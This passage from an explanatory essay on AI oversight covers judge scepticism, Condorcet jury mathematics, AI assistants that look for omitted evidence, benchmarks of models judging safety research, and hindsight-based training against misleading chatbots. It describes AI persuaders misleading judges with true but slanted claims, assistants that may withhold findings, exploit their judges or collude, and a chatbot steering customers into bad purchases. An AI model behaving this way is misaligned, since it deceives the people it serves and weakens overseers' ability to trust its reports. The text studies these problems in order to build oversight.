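Training can also make people more sceptical of all arguments, including sound ones. Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of sound arguments and 50 per cent of misleading ones. After a warning she becomes stricter and accepts 63 per cent of the sound arguments and 31 per cent of the misleading ones. She now rejects many more misleading arguments but also more sound ones, so if the two kinds are equally common, her accuracy rises only from 65 to 66 per cent. In signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say yes, this is a change in threshold rather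 than ability.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used this theory to reanalyse earlier studies of inoculation games. They found that the games had not improved people's ability to tell true news from false, and had mostly made people more inclined to call any news false. Johannes Leder and colleagues found in 2024 that adding exercises with feedback did improve that ability. A plausible reason is that players who learn they have wrongly rejected a true story have grounds to be less strict next time.

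AI judges can show the same trade-off. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell weak research proposals from sound ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4 per cent of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, it recognised 55.6 per cent of the weak proposals but only 74.4 per cent of the sound ones. The stricter prompt would cut the share of correct verdicts from 91 to 73 per cent if nine proposals in ten were sound, but raise it from 15 to 57 per cent if only one in ten were.

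General suspicion matters less in a debate, where the judge has to pick one of two answers. If she discounts both sides equally, the same side still wins. In consultancy, general suspicion makes her reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### What a jury can correct

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of group verdicts in 1785. Suppose *n* judges, an odd number, decide independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

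*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. If seven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 71 per cent of the time. If a shared bias lowers each judge to 40 per cent, the majority is right only 29 per cent of the time. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent in the first case and zero in the second.

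A developer will usually face a mixture of the two cases without knowing which questions trigger the bias. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on two thirds of the questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. Her average is 60 per cent, so she looks as reliable as a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time on every question. The table shows how often the majority is right in each case.

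| Number of judges | 60% on every question | 70% on two thirds, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 71% | 68% |
| 21 | 83% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, adding judges eventually makes the jury less accurate. As the jury grows, it becomes almost certain to be right on two thirds of the questions and wrong on the rest. A developer who measured only the average accuracy of individual judges could not tell which column applied.

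Replacing some judges can help much more than adding new ones. Suppose all seven judges on the drug question assume that newer medicines are better, and each is right 40 per cent of the time. Adding fourteen more judges with the same assumption lowers the majority's accuracy from 29 to 17 per cent. Replacing four of the original seven with judges who don't share the assumption, and who are right 70 per cent of the time, raises it to 66 per cent. The new judges may have biases of their own, as long as those biases don't lead them to the same wrong answer on the same questions.

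Mixed juries also make tailoring harder. A persuader facing seven judges who all worry about heart problems needs only one heart trial. If each judge has a different worry, it has to address at least four worries to win a majority, and these may not fit within a word limit. But people with different backgrounds can still share a bias. Selection neglect is so common that cardiologists, statisticians and patients on the same jury might all overlook the missing trials. Models from different companies may also have learned the same errors from similar training data, although Carro and colleagues' mixed panels did gain more from discussion than panels of identical copies.

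UK AISI's list of open questions asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to judges who are confident, or to those whose confidence better predicts their accuracy. For independent judges, the best weight for a vote is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the judge is right. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time should then count about 3.4 times as much as one who is right 60 per cent of the time. A judge who is right 40 per cent of the time gets a negative weight, so the developer should count her vote for the other side. This would make a known bias useful, but the developer has to know *p* for the type of question at hand. Irving's proposal to let an opponent overrule some of the judge's answers is meant for cases where the developer doesn't know *p*.

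### Assistants that look for slant

An AI assistant could address selection neglect by searching for the trials that a persuader left out. It could also trace twelve reports to four trials, or point out that a debater's reply did not quite answer the question. The judge can check these points more easily than the persuader's whole case. For example, she can look up a missing trial once she knows it exists.

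Checking what the assistant does not mention is much harder. If it reports no missing trials, the judge can't tell whether there were none, whether it failed to find them, or whether it withheld them. She then has to trust that the assistant left nothing out, just as she had to trust the persuader. A second assistant could check the first, but somebody would have to check the second as well. Assistants trained on judges' approval may also learn to exploit the judges. If the assistant is a different and simpler model than the persuader, the two are less likely to share faults or work together, but a simple model may miss a subtle omission.

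Even an honest assistant can be hard to use well. UK AISI warns that people may ignore an assistant out of overconfidence or follow it slavishly, and that they struggle to stay attentive when almost everything they review is fine. Suppose one argument in a hundred is misleading, and an assistant flags 90 per cent of the misleading arguments and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 arguments, it flags 90 misleading ones and 495 sound ones, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings are right. If a judge investigates every warning, she will spend most of her effort on sound arguments, but if she learns to dismiss the warnings, she will miss the 90 misleading ones.

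Assistants could also train judges instead of advising them. Some AI safety researchers have proposed having one system practise misleading people while another studies its successes and describes the first system's techniques. To prepare judges for truthful persuasion, developers could limit the first system to true statements and use questions with known answers, so that judges learn after each exercise whether the system misled them. Such feedback protected participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but the participants may have learned only to distrust a persuader that was always wrong. Exercises should therefore also include sound arguments for right answers.

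Some techniques will be much more informative than others. If persuaders use a technique in 60 per cent of arguments for wrong answers and 20 per cent of arguments for right ones, spotting it should triple the judge's odds that the answer is wrong. If they use it equally often for both, spotting it is no evidence. These frequencies will change once persuaders train against judges who know the signs, so the exercises would need regular updating. The exercises would also produce a catalogue of ways to mislead people, which human manipulators could use. Some techniques may be too subtle or complicated to teach.

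### Can models judge safety research?

An assistant that recommends a verdict needs good judgement of its own. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to research questions. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

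Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent. Nearly all the scores were too close to 50 per cent to rule out guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points and the ranking of models means little.

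Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about four of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when models compare two proposals that answer the same question, they pay too much attention to how well each one addresses it. If so, a persuader could exploit this bias by echoing the question closely, and a panel of models that shared the bias would do worse than a single model.

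The human scores also show how to get more consistent verdicts from experts. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues from another pair 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, and counting only the verdicts they were strongly confident in, agreement rose to 68 per cent. Some of the original disagreements came from simple misreadings, which discussion can correct. Higher agreement does not show that the verdicts were more accurate, because nobody knows which of these proposals would have produced the better research, and researchers who share a mistaken theory would also agree with one another.

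Models seem to do better where someone can score the outcome. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments whose results could be scored. On questions without a clear answer, a model's verdict can also depend on how it is asked. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) found that small changes to the set-up could produce very different verdicts on the same kind of question. AI assistance is therefore likely to be most reliable on questions with scorable outcomes, where judges need it least. For safety research, current models seem better suited to finding omitted evidence that a person can check than to recommending which proposal to accept.

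### Waiting for the consequences

A judge rating advice has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating once the outcome is known. Suppose a shop's chatbot describes a television in a way that leaves a customer 90 per cent sure it has the 8K resolution she wants, when the true probability is 10 per cent. If a television with 8K is worth 1 to her and one without it is worth −1, she expects a value of 0.8 when she buys it, but its real expected value is −0.8. Training on a later rating would reward the chatbot for the value she actually gets instead of the value she expected at the time of purchase.

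This approach has an important advantage against truthful persuasion, because nobody has to find a false statement. A true but misleading statement that leads to a bad purchase gets a bad rating, just as a lie would. The customer doesn't need to work out how the chatbot misled her.

Real consequences are slow and can be harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. Their training works as follows:

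1. A model playing the customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next, reveals whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.
3. The simulated customer compares two such interactions and says which service was better.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

The world model's prediction about the product may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so a misleading description from the chatbot can't make it less accurate.

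Liang and colleagues tested the method with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama 3 8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirement. The researchers scored each decision as −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the participant bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

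| Training | Rating at the time | Rating afterwards | Value of the decision | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Participants advised by the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing. Outside shopping, the model trained with hindsight also did better than the original on tests of hallucination and sycophancy, while the one trained on immediate ratings did slightly worse on average.

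The experiment tested the method under favourable conditions, because each customer had a definite requirement and the researchers knew every product's features. The simulation could therefore reveal the truth. In the drug case, a world model could reveal which drug was safer only if it already contained the answer to the judge's question. It might instead reproduce the judge's assumption that newer medicines are better. Nothing the chatbot said could influence that error, but training would still reward it for steering people towards the new drug.

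Even in hindsight, people can fail to learn what they lost by being talked out of a choice. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so those whom the chatbot had steered away from a good product would never find out that it was good. Similarly, a patient who takes the new drug learns how she fares on it, but not how she would have fared on the old one.

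Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. Long delays are a particular problem for training, because it requires ratings within days or weeks and a rare side effect might take years to appear. If judges waited for the real consequences before rating a claim that an AI system is safe to deploy, the system would have to be deployed first.
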